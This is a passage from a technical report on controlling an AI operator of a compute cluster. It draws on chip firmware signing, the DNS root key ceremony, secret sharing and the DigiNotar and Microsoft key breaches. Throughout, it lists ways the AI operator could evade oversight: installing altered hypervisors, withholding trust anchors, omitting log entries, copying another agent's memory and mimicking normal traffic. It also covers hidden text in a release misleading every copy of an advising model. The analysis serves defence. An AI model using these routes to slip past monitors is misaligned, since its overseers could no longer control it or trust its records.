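The owner key can stay offline during an emergency, because an application key is enough to sign a patch. If the application key leaks, the owner key can replace it. Caliptra can install new firmware without restarting the server, so A might not have to stop working while a signed patch is installed. Caliptra does require a restart for any update that changes the owner's keys or the first part of the firmware.

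### Chipmakers' keys and the first owner

The chipmaker's signing key remains a danger under every arrangement. On OpenTitan, someone who had the creator's key could sign an extension that ignores the owner's keys, and S could install it. An older version of OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes how to invalidate a compromised key permanently during manufacture, which doesn't help chips already in servers. Caliptra is stronger here because a thief with the vendor's firmware key still needs the owner's signature, and chips in use can revoke the vendor's key and move to the next one.

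The vendor also certifies each chip's identity, so anyone who stole the key used to sign those certificates could forge reports, as with confidential machines. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows whoever reads a report to check the chip against a trustworthy registry of devices instead of relying on the vendor's certificate. The principals could keep such a registry for the few hundred chips on a cluster, but it would be much harder for a cloud company with millions of servers.

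In Hillier and Zhang's proposed scheme, a new chip accepts the first owner's key that anyone installs. They accept this risk because the scheme spares buyers and vendors a complicated handover, and they rely on reports and recovery procedures to catch abuse. But S sets up new servers, so it would also normally be the first to install a key. The outside body should install its keys before a server joins S's network, and then check the chip's report. It should check again after any repair, because a vendor's override leaves the chip open to whoever claims it first.

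Someone may also have copied a chip's built-in secret at the factory or during delivery. Caliptra lets the owner add fresh random data when the chip arrives, which gives it a new identity that can't be worked out from the copied secret. The owner can do this twice. The owner must then register the new identity and ignore any other. If the registration passes through S, S can register an identity it created instead.

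### Old firmware with valid signatures

If the office computer requires a minimum version number, it will withhold the books from a server running an old, flawed release. But the server would still run that release, because the outside body's signature on it remains valid.

Caliptra guards against this with a counter in its fuses. The chip refuses firmware whose security version number is below the counter, however valid its signatures. The specification guarantees only 64 steps and expects owners to use them sparingly. An owner who raised the counter every month could exhaust it in five years and four months. Raising it also rules out going back if the new release turns out to be faulty. In practice, owners will probably raise it only for serious flaws, leaving other old releases usable. (A vendor can also turn the counter off, if another part of the server is meant to do this job.)

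Ownership transfer can reopen the gap. In Hillier and Zhang's scheme, the owner sets the minimum version, but it returns to the vendor's baseline when the chip changes hands. Anyone with the locking key could therefore give up ownership of the chip, claim it again and load an old release. The scheme also lets the owner choose whether the locking key must sign a random number or a fixed value to unlock a chip. If the value is fixed, the same signature always works, and S, which carries these commands, could keep a copy and reuse it. The outside body should therefore insist on random numbers.

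### What an open design lets outsiders check

Open designs partly answer Gloria Z's concern that outsiders can't inspect how chips are designed and made. Anyone can read OpenTitan's circuits and firmware. According to Google, its developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. A company may buy the chip or have a manufacturer make it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks on production chips that use lasers or measure the signals the chips give off. The test tools are public, so another laboratory can repeat the work.

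But even if the design is sound, reading it doesn't show whether the chip in the server matches it. Caliptra's specification leaves the physical layout and the factory's own components to each vendor. A Caliptra block takes up less than a square millimetre of a much larger chip, most of which is usually secret. The block records the measurements that the rest of the chip sends. The specification lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat, with no mitigation beside it.

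An open design doesn't give its users a vote either. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters majority. Outsiders would still be able to see a change that weakened the chip, whereas buyers of a closed design can't expect to.

### A reader who can refuse

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a system that is meant to identify and isolate a compromised chip in a Google data centre. Google can then take the machine out of service. This is a good defence against an intruder, because Google reads the system's reports and wants to remove the intruder. If S filled Google's role on the cluster, S would be reading reports about its own conduct.

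The manufacturer's office computer should therefore read them instead. Besides the measurements, it should check that the owner's key belongs to the outside body, that the key is locked in, that the version numbers are recent and that the list of changes contains no unapproved release. If any check fails, it can withhold the key to the books. If S switches to an altered hypervisor after the key is sent, the next report may reveal the change, but S may already have the key. The office can limit this loss by giving each session a key to only the files that A needs that day.

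The manufacturer also has to be able to keep operating while it refuses. S can install an unapproved release, let the check fail and wait. If the manufacturer can't pay its suppliers without A, someone in the office will eventually tell the computer to accept the report. The second copy of A, kept with another host for outages, would also let the manufacturer keep refusing.

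## The DNS root key ceremony and the key change of October 2026

An outside body that holds the owner key for S's servers must protect it from thieves, dishonest members and accidental loss. The best-documented example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Four times a year, a group meets to use this key in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure that anyone can watch online. On 11 October 2026 the custodians changed to a new root key, for only the second time since 2010.

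### A root key that signs only keys

A program called a resolver finds a website by starting from the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .jp. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, adds signatures that let resolvers detect false answers. The chain of signatures begins with the root key, and resolvers that check signatures store its public half as their trust anchor.

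The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the root key and checks requests to change the root zone. It is part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Verisign, an American company, makes the changes and signs the zone with a working key, which it replaces every quarter. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps to guard one of these keys from helping to guard the other.

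The root key signs only a short list of keys, which includes Verisign's current working key. The working key signs everything else. A resolver that receives the entry for .com therefore checks that

- the working key signed the entry, and
- the root key signed a list that contains the working key and has not expired.

A signature on the list lasts at most 21 days, so Verisign needs a steady supply of new ones.

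### Seven people and two safes

IANA keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles. A fifth group is needed only to restore the key from a backup.

| Role | Number needed | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | One | The safe room, together with the witness |
| Internal witness | One | The safe room, together with the administrator |
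| Safe controllers | One of two for each safe | One safe with the HSMs and another with the credentials |
| Crypto officers | Three of the site's seven | The credentials that activate an HSM |
| Recovery shareholders | Five of seven, for restoring backups only | Shares of the key that encrypts the backups |

The officers and shareholders come from outside ICANN and Verisign. Each officer keeps a physical key to a deposit box inside one of the safes, and the box holds that officer's credential card in a tamper-evident bag. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the cards' PIN, which is 11223344 for every card. A thief who knows the PIN would still need to get three cards out of the safe.

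The recovery shareholders keep their shares in different parts of the world, at home or somewhere else under their own control. Once a year, each has to prove to IANA that they still have their share.

### The ceremony of 12 November 2026

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a request file with the public keys for the coming quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The quarter has nine slots of about ten days, and each slot needs its own signed list of keys.

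The latest ceremony, the 63rd, took place in Culpeper, and its purpose was to sign the working key for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's rules and the files in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) together give roughly this sequence:

1. The ceremony began at 1 p.m. local time. The administrator and the witness opened the safe room, the safe controllers opened the safes, and three officers took their credentials out of their deposit boxes.
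2. The participants started a signing computer that has no network connection. Its operating system came from an image that IANA publishes with its fingerprint.
3. They carried Verisign's request to the computer on removable media. IANA had to confirm the request's fingerprint with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
4. The officers' credentials went into the HSM one at a time, which activated the root key.
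5. The HSM signed the lists in four runs. The first began at 19:25 UTC and the last at 19:39.
6. The participants shut the HSM down, sealed the equipment and credentials in new bags, and locked them away.

The signing took about 15 minutes of an afternoon ceremony that IANA had scheduled for four and a half hours. According to Filip's slides about the ceremonies, one in 2022 that included some extra work involved 14 people, lasted six hours and followed a 54-page script.

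IANA broadcasts each ceremony and then publishes the footage from three audit cameras, the computer's logs and a copy of the script annotated with what happened. An accounting firm audits the arrangements every year, and IANA (2026) reports that the latest audit of the root key was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. This is good evidence that people follow the procedures. S could not easily stage such a ceremony on its own, because the officers are independent people who know whether they attended.

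### How long the operator can act alone

The officers authorise a key for a limited time, and Verisign then uses it every day to sign entries they never see. A ceremony therefore limits how long Verisign can use the key but not what it signs.

The limit is also longer than 21 days. At the November ceremony, IANA signed the lists for all nine slots of the quarter so that Verisign could work independently throughout. The ninth slot begins on 22 March 2027, and its signature expires around 12 April. If IANA had lost confidence in Verisign the day after the ceremony and refused to sign anything more, Verisign could still have used its working key for the root zone for five months. IANA could have stopped this sooner only by getting the world's resolvers to stop trusting the root key that signed the lists.

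An outsider who stole the working key would have less time. Once Verisign had switched to lists without that key, the thief could keep deceiving resolvers only with an old list, for at most 21 days. That limit holds only if the thief doesn't also have the lists for later slots, which IANA's rules class as confidential.

Suppose the three principals hold ceremonies of their own. Their root key signs a working key for S, and S uses it to approve the programs that run on the cluster. The principals can end S's authority by declining to renew it, but until it expires, S can approve an altered hypervisor and read A's books. More frequent ceremonies would shorten S's term without restricting what S can do during it.

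The principals could restrict S by stating in each grant what the working key may be used for, such as restarting A from an approved copy. The machines that check S's signatures would then reject any other use. DNSSEC has no such restriction, since its working key is valid for every entry in the root zone. For hypervisor releases, the working key should go to the outside approver instead of S, so that the root key can stay locked away even when a patch is urgent.

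S's term can also be short without constant meetings. When IANA expects difficulty holding future ceremonies, its rules let it sign further ahead than usual and keep the extra signatures until they are due. In April 2020, when officers could not travel, it signed for three quarters at once, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records. The principals could do this routinely by signing thirteen grants at every quarterly ceremony, each valid for a different week, and leaving them with a clerk outside the cluster. The clerk would send S one grant a week. If the principals lost confidence in S, they would tell the clerk to stop, and S's authority would end within a week.

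The clerk needs much less trust than a holder of the root key, because the clerk can't create or extend a grant. A dishonest clerk could give S the rest of the quarter's grants all at once, but the principals would then be no worse off than IANA is with Verisign.

### Replacing the key on 11 October 2026

IANA generated the new root key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. It had generated another a year earlier but abandoned it because the HSM model that held it was nearing the end of its life, according to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026). The root key therefore depends on which HSM models manufacturers continue to offer, however well it is protected from theft.

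The timetable comes mostly from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone, on standby |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update themselves should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing, and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
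| 22 March 2027 | The old key leaves the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | IANA plans to begin deleting the old private key |

A resolver that updates itself accepts a new root key after it has appeared for 30 days on lists signed by the current key. If a thief steals the current key and uses it to introduce a false successor, the delay gives the real custodians a month to notice and respond.

On 11 October, Verisign only had to start publishing signatures that the HSM had made with the root key on 12 August, at the ceremony in El Segundo that IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records. The HSM also made signatures there for postponing the change and for going back to the old key. *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* attributes such additional signing to the need for several fallback scenarios. That need also explains the four runs in November. Judging by the labels on the logs, one run prepared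 the revocation, another allowed IANA to postpone it, and the others were for backing out. IANA can reverse every step until it revokes the old key.

Knowing whether resolvers were ready was the hard part, because they belong to internet providers, companies and households all over the world, and IANA can't inspect them. Some send a signal that lists the keys they trust, but Wessels and Arends recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that few did so before the first change, which ICANN had planned for October 2017. Some resolvers reported keys that had never existed in the root zone, and others sent contradictory signals. ICANN postponed the change for a year to investigate.

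The signals were more encouraging this time. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, well over 90 per cent of the resolvers that sent them listed the new key by March 2025, but this figure excludes resolvers that send no signal. Two days before the change, Huston (2026) considered how many resolvers had learned the new key in *Rolling the root key*. Huston writes for APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region and has measured the readiness of resolvers for both changes.

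Few problems with the key change were publicly reported. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints on user forums. In one, an administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed names, so emails were stuck. In the other, the owner of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key.

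DNSSEC is designed to produce these failures, since a resolver rejects any answer it can't verify. But the users did nothing wrong on 11 October, and although the safeguard worked as intended, it looked just like an outage to them.

A cluster with three principals could change its root key much faster, because only a few office computers and some hundreds of chips would need the new trust anchor. If the announcement reaches an office only through S's network, S can withhold it. The office computer would then reject genuine approvals from the day of the change, and A would stop working. S could not insert a false anchor as long as the computer accepts only anchors signed with the old root key. The principals should still deliver each new anchor by a route S doesn't control and confirm that it arrived.

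They should also have the next key ready early. For 21 months, resolvers could learn a spare root key before they needed it, and IANA could have switched to it sooner in an emergency. After the revocation in January 2027, there will be no spare until IANA generates and distributes another. It plans to generate that key on 30 April.

### Sharing a secret with a polynomial

Each recovery shareholder has one share of a secret, and any five of them can reconstruct it. The standard method for splitting a secret this way, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

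Take a scheme with seven holders in which any three can recover the secret. Let the secret be 11, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x² (mod 17)

The secret is f(0), and holder number i receives f(i):

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
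| Share | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 6 |

Any three holders can work out the polynomial and so the secret. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation reduces to

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 6 − 48 + 2 = −40 = 11 (mod 17)

If holders 1 and 2 meet without a third, they know only that the secret is f(3) + 9 (mod 17). The missing share could be any of the 17 possible values, and each gives a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A faster computer would not help them. Real schemes use a much larger prime in place of 17, so that nobody can try every possible secret.

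The machine that combines the shares obtains the secret, unlike in the multiparty signing that cryptocurrency exchanges use. IANA combines its shares inside an HSM, and the principals would have to combine theirs outside S's cluster. They would have to create the shares outside the cluster too, because the machine that creates them has the secret from the start.

### Choosing a quorum

A quorum has to be hard for a thief to assemble but easy for the rightful holders. Suppose that n people hold credentials and any m of them can use the key. If each is independently compromised with probability p, a thief gets a quorum with probability

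Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The holders are blocked if more than n − m of them are unavailable, and the probability of that comes from the same formula with n − m + 1 in place of m. With a 5 per cent chance that any one holder is compromised and a 10 per cent chance that any one is unavailable, the results are:

| Holders needed | A thief gets a quorum | The holders are blocked |
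|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0073 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000125 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0038 | 0.0002 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000006 | 0.026 |

Requiring all three holders is thirty times safer against theft than requiring three of seven, but it blocks the holders more than a quarter of the time. Three of five is better than two of three on both counts, so it is a sensible choice for the cluster if the principals can find five suitable people. IANA's thresholds also suit their uses, with three of seven officers required for a key that people use every quarter and five of seven shareholders for a backup that they hardly ever need.

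IANA's practice statement claims that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. Three of seven officers would miss that target by a wide margin, as the table shows, so the other roles have to make up the difference. Assume one administrator, one witness and two controllers for each safe. A single dishonest controller out of two is enough to open a safe, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The chance that every barrier falls is then

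0.0038 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in 11 million. The 5 per cent is IANA's assumption, not something that anyone has measured, and the calculation treats people's dishonesty as independent. Colleagues who work for the same employer may well influence each other.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who invent such schemes, annulled an election of its officers because nobody could decrypt the result. The voting system encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held a share of the decryption key. Decryption required all three shares, so that no two trustees could read votes in secret, but one trustee permanently lost a share. The association held another election, this time requiring only two of the three shares to decrypt the result.

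The IACR could recover by asking its members to vote again. If a cluster's chips accept only firmware with a valid owner's signature, however, losing the owner key could leave its servers unable to install any patch until someone replaced the chips. The probabilities in the table also understate the risk from lost shares. Unlike a holder's absence while travelling, the loss of a share is permanent, and losses accumulate every year unless someone checks, so IANA's yearly inventory is worth copying.

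IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) includes a plan for losing the root key altogether. Verisign would still have signatures for at least another 33 days. IANA would aim to publish a temporary trust anchor within 48 hours, and resolver operators would have at least 30 days to install it. The procedure also covers a compromised key and officers who can't attend in person.

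### When one AI serves every holder

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose seven people hold the owner key and need to approve a hypervisor release, but none of them can read its code. Each asks an AI assistant whether the release is safe, and all seven assistants are copies of one model. If text hidden in the release has a 5 per cent chance of misleading the model, it will probably mislead every copy or none.

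The chance that a bad release gets three approvals is then about 0.05, thirteen times what it would be if the holders were independent. When there are only three holders and all must approve, the chance is also 0.05, but that is four hundred times what it would be with independent holders.

More generally, let c be the probability of an event that compromises all the holders together, and Q the figure from the table. The total is

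c + (1 − c)·Q

With c = 0.01, the result is about 0.014 for three of seven and 0.010 for three of three. The choice of quorum now matters little, and the principals would gain far more by reducing c.

S could be that common cause even if it is no one's assistant. It might write the summary of each release, build the image for the signing computer, keep the list of holders or arrange their travel. An AI that already runs the infrastructure would be a natural choice for any of these jobs. The holders should divide this work among people and tools independent of S, and at least one holder should examine the release without the model the others use.

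Physical credentials still help. An assistant that has been misled, or that S controls, can give an officer bad advice but can't take a card out of a safe in Virginia. To use the key, S would need several people to travel to the same room and follow a script in front of cameras. The ceremony carries over to an AI operator better than most human safeguards because its custodians are people and the operator is kept outside the room. IANA's background checks, credit checks and threat of dismissal would apply to the cluster's key holders, though not to S.

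### Screens, locks and broken algorithms

The officers at a ceremony still have to trust the signing computer to show the right fingerprint and send the right list to the HSM, because they can't compute a signature by hand. Bybit's signers approved a theft because they relied on a false display. IANA reduces the risk by keeping the computer offline, publishing its operating system and confirming the request with Verisign separately. The root key also signs only lists of keys in a fixed format, which software can check much more easily than a message that runs a program. Hypervisor releases are harder to check, since the code can be malicious even when the fingerprints match.

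Counting the officers needed for a quorum also leaves out the risk of equipment failure. In February 2020 the lock on a safe in El Segundo failed, and nobody could reach the contents until a locksmith drilled it open. Having all seven officers present would not have helped. IANA held the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for a quarter that began on 1 April, and IANA had a second site. IANA has since scheduled maintenance for the safes. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes a scripted and filmed session on 29 April 2026 solely for maintaining one of them.

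The principals could accept the same delay only if they never needed their root key urgently. This is another reason to give the patch approver a working key and to renew that key at least a month before it expires.

Safes can't protect the root key from someone who can calculate it. The key uses RSA, a signature scheme in which the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find those primes can compute the private key. The root key's N has 2,048 bits. Nobody has publicly factored a number of that length, but IANA's policy is only to use a key that should withstand attack for its expected period of use. IANA estimates that period at five years, and the key that stopped signing in October 2026 had been signing for eight.

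The October change did not address this, since it replaced the key but kept the algorithm, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out. ICANN now plans to move from RSA to ECDSA, which is based on different mathematics. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records twelve responses to the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. According to Domain Brief, ICANN will go ahead with the plan unchanged, generating an ECDSA key in 2027 and phasing out the RSA key in 2029. ECDSA has much shorter keys and signatures than RSA, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break either.

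A sudden break in RSA before 2029 would complicate replacing the root key, because resolvers accept a new key if the old one has signed it. An attacker who could forge that signature could introduce a false key that resolvers couldn't distinguish from one issued by IANA. Resolver operators would have to get the new key another way, such as through a software update, and many devices would get it late or never.

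The cluster's principals can prepare for this more easily than IANA can. They could keep two root keys based on different mathematics, store both trust anchors in every office computer, and require a signature from each key before accepting a release or a new anchor. An attacker who broke only one algorithm then couldn't forge an approval. However, the principals would have to look after a second set of key shares, and losing either key would stop the cluster from getting patches.

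## DigiNotar and Microsoft: who can detect and revoke a compromised root

IANA had more than two years to prepare to change its root key, and nobody had stolen the old one. When someone misuses a key, its owner has to notice and then get everyone who relies on the key to stop accepting it. At the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011 and at Microsoft in 2023, outsiders noticed misuse that the operator had missed. Outsiders could also end DigiNotar's authority themselves, but only Microsoft could withdraw its own key.

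Human intruders carried out both attacks, and the operators wanted to keep them out. S would have both an intruder's access and an operator's control over the records.

### How an intruder got certificates from DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that signs certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, and in general any authority on the list can vouch for any website. A DigiNotar certificate for Google would therefore work even if Google had never asked for one.

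Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the DigiNotar break-in for the security company Fox-IT. DigiNotar kept its signing servers and HSMs in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a pair of interlocking doors, but the intruder came in over the network on 17 June 2011, through web servers with outdated software. By early July the intruder had administrator rights on the signing servers, and Fox-IT later found that all eight were compromised.

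The HSMs signed whatever these servers sent if an employee had activated the key with a smartcard and a PIN. Many keys were always active because the servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. So the intruder, like the thieves at Binance, could use keys without copying them. Fox-IT identified at least 531 false certificates, the first of which dates from 10 July.

### Logs on the compromised servers

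The signing software kept its logs on the servers it ran on. It signed the entries in blocks, and all but two of the log files passed the signature check. But a signature can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. Somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on one server for eight hours. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also could not rule out that the intruder had backed up the database and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the backup. They concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing.

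Records kept elsewhere were more useful. On 19 July, staff repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the administrative records in DigiNotar's back office, and the test exposed false certificates. DigiNotar also reported that one authority, which served payment systems in shops, had its smartcard in a vault throughout the intrusion. That was the only authority on the eight servers whose certificates Fox-IT thought people could still trust.

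### A warning on one user's screen

DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the break-in. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts this failure first among the problems in the case.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites. Its serial number remained only in a database file deleted from the server. In August an attacker used this certificate to intercept connections to Google, almost all of them in Iran. Browsers that received the certificate sent requests to DigiNotar's status server to check whether it was still valid. These requests came from 298,140 IP addresses.

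On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning displayed by Chrome, Google's browser. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, known as pinning, which did not depend on trusting DigiNotar. That check caught the false certificate 49 days after the HSMs had begun signing for the intruder. It worked because Google made both the browser and the websites, so most other websites had no such protection.

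### Removing DigiNotar's trust anchors

DigiNotar could revoke a certificate only by its serial number, and for 198 of the 531 Fox-IT found a log entry but no number. On 1 September, DigiNotar therefore reversed the rule on its status server. If F is the set of serial numbers known to be false and V the set in DigiNotar's own records, the change for a certificate numbered n was

from "valid unless n ∈ F" to "valid only if n ∈ V"

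This dealt with unknown false certificates, but not with copies of known genuine ones. The signing software could apparently produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an earlier one but a different public key. Some older browsers also never checked the status server, and most others accepted a certificate if they received no response, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the request.

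The remaining remedy was to stop trusting DigiNotar. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers did the same if they had not already. Because the trust anchors were in the browser makers' own software, they could delete DigiNotar's public key in an update without DigiNotar's help or access to its HSMs. The deletion would have worked just as well against an unwilling operator, but it protected only people who installed the update. On 20 September a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

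### Certificate transparency

Engineers at Google responded to the breach by designing certificate transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required it for every new certificate from a publicly trusted authority. It usually works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, typically a day.
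3. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has receipts from recognised logs with at least two different operators.
5. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates in their names.

Today, an intruder who used DigiNotar's servers to issue a certificate for Google would have to log it, or browsers would reject it. Once it was logged, Google could find it within a day or so. To avoid both detection and rejection, the intruder would need the help of log operators as well as the authority's key.

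The logs are Merkle trees, like PunkGo's, so a single root hash represents all the entries. Someone watching a log also needs to know that its operator has only added entries since the last visit. Suppose the log had four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, and now has six. The old and new roots are

R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(h₅ ‖ h₆))

The watcher has kept R₄. The operator supplies R₆ and the value H(h₅ ‖ h₆), and the watcher checks that the second equation holds. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the equation would fail. The watcher doesn't need to download the old entries again, which matters when a log has hundreds of millions of them.

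Certificate transparency doesn't prevent an authority from signing a false certificate, and it exposes one only if somebody checks the logs. It also doesn't reveal the theft of a genuine website's private key, because the thief can use the website's existing certificate.

### Microsoft's consumer key and business mail

The key stolen from Microsoft was for signing login tokens. When a person logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token stating who they are, and the mail server accepts it in place of a password. Anyone with the signing key can forge a token for anybody.

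The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports an investigation by a US panel of government and industry experts. A hacking group linked to China had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business mail, but Microsoft published its consumer and business keys through one service and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. Some mail systems therefore accepted tokens signed with consumer keys when they should have required business keys. This let the hackers open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations.

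The hackers chose their targets carefully. The attack affected 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, by Microsoft's count. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted its staff that an old key was still in use.

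### A customer's rule and a paid log

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest activity Microsoft has identified. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to detect applications opening mailboxes in unusual ways. The rule relied on a detailed log of access to messages, which Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought that licence, and a small organisation would have struggled to analyse so much data anyway.

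Microsoft turned the log on for other victims afterwards, but it had not collected their earlier data. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but records it provided later showed access on 6 June. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims had no such logs either.

Nobody has established how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole it and that the hackers obtained it with a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when it fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

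The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It criticised the late correction because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the weakness, and customers needed that information to judge their own risk. It also noted that other cloud companies already had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

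One of these safeguards is a database of every token that the identity system issues. A server then accepts a token t only if

the signature on t is valid ∧ t is in the database

A thief with the key can meet only the first condition. DigiNotar's repaired test used the same principle, comparing what the HSMs had signed with what the company had meant to sign. On S's cluster, S could add its own tokens to the database, so someone else would have to maintain the database.

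### Where Microsoft keeps its signing keys now

Microsoft (2024) responded to the board with plans to keep signing keys in protected hardware, replace them automatically and limit what each key covers. According to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), Microsoft was by then generating, storing and automatically replacing the keys for consumer and business logins in hardware security modules (HSMs).

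Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April that the consumer signing service had also moved into confidential virtual machines. It says the changes defend against the methods Microsoft suspects the hackers used, so the cause was still unproved. Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 progress says about 95 per cent of business signing machines had moved. The July announcement, *Securing our future* (2026), gives no newer figure. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions published firmware and drivers for the HSM chips in Microsoft's cloud, which should help outsiders inspect the chips.

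Automatic key replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, but hardware security modules (HSMs) alone would not stop an intruder like the one who breached DigiNotar. Microsoft still operates the HSMs, the signing machines and the mail servers, so it still has the power to revoke keys, as it did in 2023.

| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruders had | The use of keys in HSMs | A signing key |
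| What alerted outsiders | A check built into a user's browser | A customer's rule, applied to a log that Microsoft supplied |
| Who could end the misuse | Browser makers, each for its own users | Microsoft |
| How long that took after the outside warning | About a week for most browsers | 11 days at most |
| What outsiders could do if the operator refused | Delete the trust anchor | Stop using the service |

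One advantage of Microsoft's control was that it could invalidate the key on its own servers within about a day of identifying it, without customers having to install anything. The hackers almost immediately went back to sending deceptive emails. They also kept trying the invalidated key, which helped Microsoft trace them because no legitimate program still used it.

A supervisor could revoke a key stolen from A just as quickly. But the principals can't count on S to revoke a key that S is misusing, so outsiders need the power to revoke it.

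### Records that S can't leave out

Copies kept outside the cluster stop S from editing its log unnoticed later, but S can still leave an entry out from the start.

Certificate transparency solves this by making acceptance depend on the log entry. The manufacturer's bank could accept a payment order from A only if it comes with a receipt from a log that an outside auditor runs. If S alters A's program and gets a false order signed, the bank will refuse it unless S logs it. Each evening the office computer compares the log with invoices that suppliers sent directly to the office. The log should contain only fingerprints of the orders, and the details should go to the office encrypted, because B's principal would like to know what its competitor is buying.

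This works only if whoever checks the receipt is outside the cluster. The gate in front of A's workspace could also require receipts, but S can change the gate.

It also doesn't work for reading. The State Department's log recorded the hackers because they requested messages from the mail server. S can copy A's memory through the hypervisor without sending a request to any server or producing a signature, so no outside party can insist on a receipt. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that customers get a log of all access to their data, including access by the cloud company itself. That would help against a dishonest employee, but the company still generates the log. The principals can't expect to detect the copying afterwards, so they have to keep S out of A's memory.

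Looking for unusual behaviour is also a weaker defence against S than it was against the hackers, because S has watched the cluster's normal traffic from the beginning and could imitate it.

The outside records need to start on the first day, because Microsoft could not recover logs it had never collected. The board advises keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. For A's key, that means the office keeps a copy of everything the key has signed.

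### Who may revoke what

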